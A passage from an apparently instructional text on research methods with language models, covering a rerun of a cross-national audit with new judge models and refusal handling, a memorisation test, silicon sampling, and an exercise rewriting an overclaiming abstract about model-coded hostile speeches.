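The team also changed parts of the method. According to *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website, GPT-4o and Claude Opus judged the original answers, while a panel of six models judged most of the new ones. A single model judged the answers from DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The original analysis included refusals, but in the new one the team excluded every prompt that a model had refused in either language.

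Excluding refusals matters much more for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused 33.6% of the prompts, than for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5%. Suppose the local-language answer is the more favourable one in 60% of the remaining comparisons for both models. If the excluded prompts could all have gone either way, the figure across all prompts would lie between 58.5% and 61% for GPT-5.5 and between 40% and 73% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's result therefore describes only the questions it answered. The team disclosed the refusal rates and the setting that reverses the exclusion, so other researchers can check how much it matters.

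The memorisation test has a similar complication. *Memorization Evidence* gives the newer models up to 256 tokens to complete a phrase, compared with 64 in the original, and the team also changed the prompting because some models replied with comments in English. The results for the older models are the original ones, so a higher rate in a newer model could come partly from the new procedure. Comparing state phrases with ordinary phrases within the same model is safer, since the model completed both under the same conditions.

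The cross-country pattern appeared again in the rerun with new models and new judges, so it does not depend on the particular models of 2023 and 2024. But because so much changed at once, a failure to find the pattern would not have shown whether the models had improved or the new method had hidden the effect. A rerun that first changes only the model, and then the judges and the treatment of refusals, would be informative whether or not the pattern appeared.

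The rerun adds less to the evidence about causes, because it did not repeat the experiment that added state-scripted articles to Llama 2's training.

The team notes that rerunning the work was easier because its subject is language models rather than people. An annotation study can be almost as easy to rerun if the researcher keeps the texts and human labels, since a new model can label the same texts in an afternoon. In silicon sampling, the human answers also go out of date. If a 2026 model fails to match a 2023 survey, the model may be wrong or people may have changed their minds, and only a new survey can show which.

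### Rewriting an abstract that claims too much

This imagined abstract uses the figures from the hostile-speech example:

> Party B is the more hostile party. ChatGPT, an unbiased coder that agrees with people 87% of the time, read 2,000 speeches and found party B significantly more hostile than party A (34.5% versus 27.5%, p < 0.001). A survey of 1,000 simulated voters confirms that the public sees party B as hostile. Language models can now replace human coders and respondents.

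Suppose the researcher used one dated model on speeches from a single year, and two people hand-labelled a random 200 further speeches from each party. No real voters took part. An abstract that matches this evidence would read:

> The data do not show whether party A or party B gave hostile speeches more often in 2025. In June 2026, the OpenAI model gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 labelled 1,000 English-language speeches from each party and flagged 34.5% of party B's and 27.5% of party A's as hostile. Two coders who did not know the speakers' parties labelled a random sample of 200 other speeches from each party. Compared with their labels, the model wrongly flagged 15% of party B's non-hostile speeches and 5% of party A's. After correction for the model's errors, the estimated gap between the parties is 0 percentage points (95% interval: −8 to +8).

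The revised version drops the 87% figure and the word "unbiased" because the figure combined two parties with very different error rates. It limits the claim to speeches from one year, since even a real gap would not show that party B's politicians are more hostile people. Readers can also see from the interval that a difference of several points in either direction remains possible.

The last sentence of the first abstract generalised from one model and one task to all language models, which the study could not support. The simulated survey does not belong in the new abstract either, because the researcher asked no real voters.
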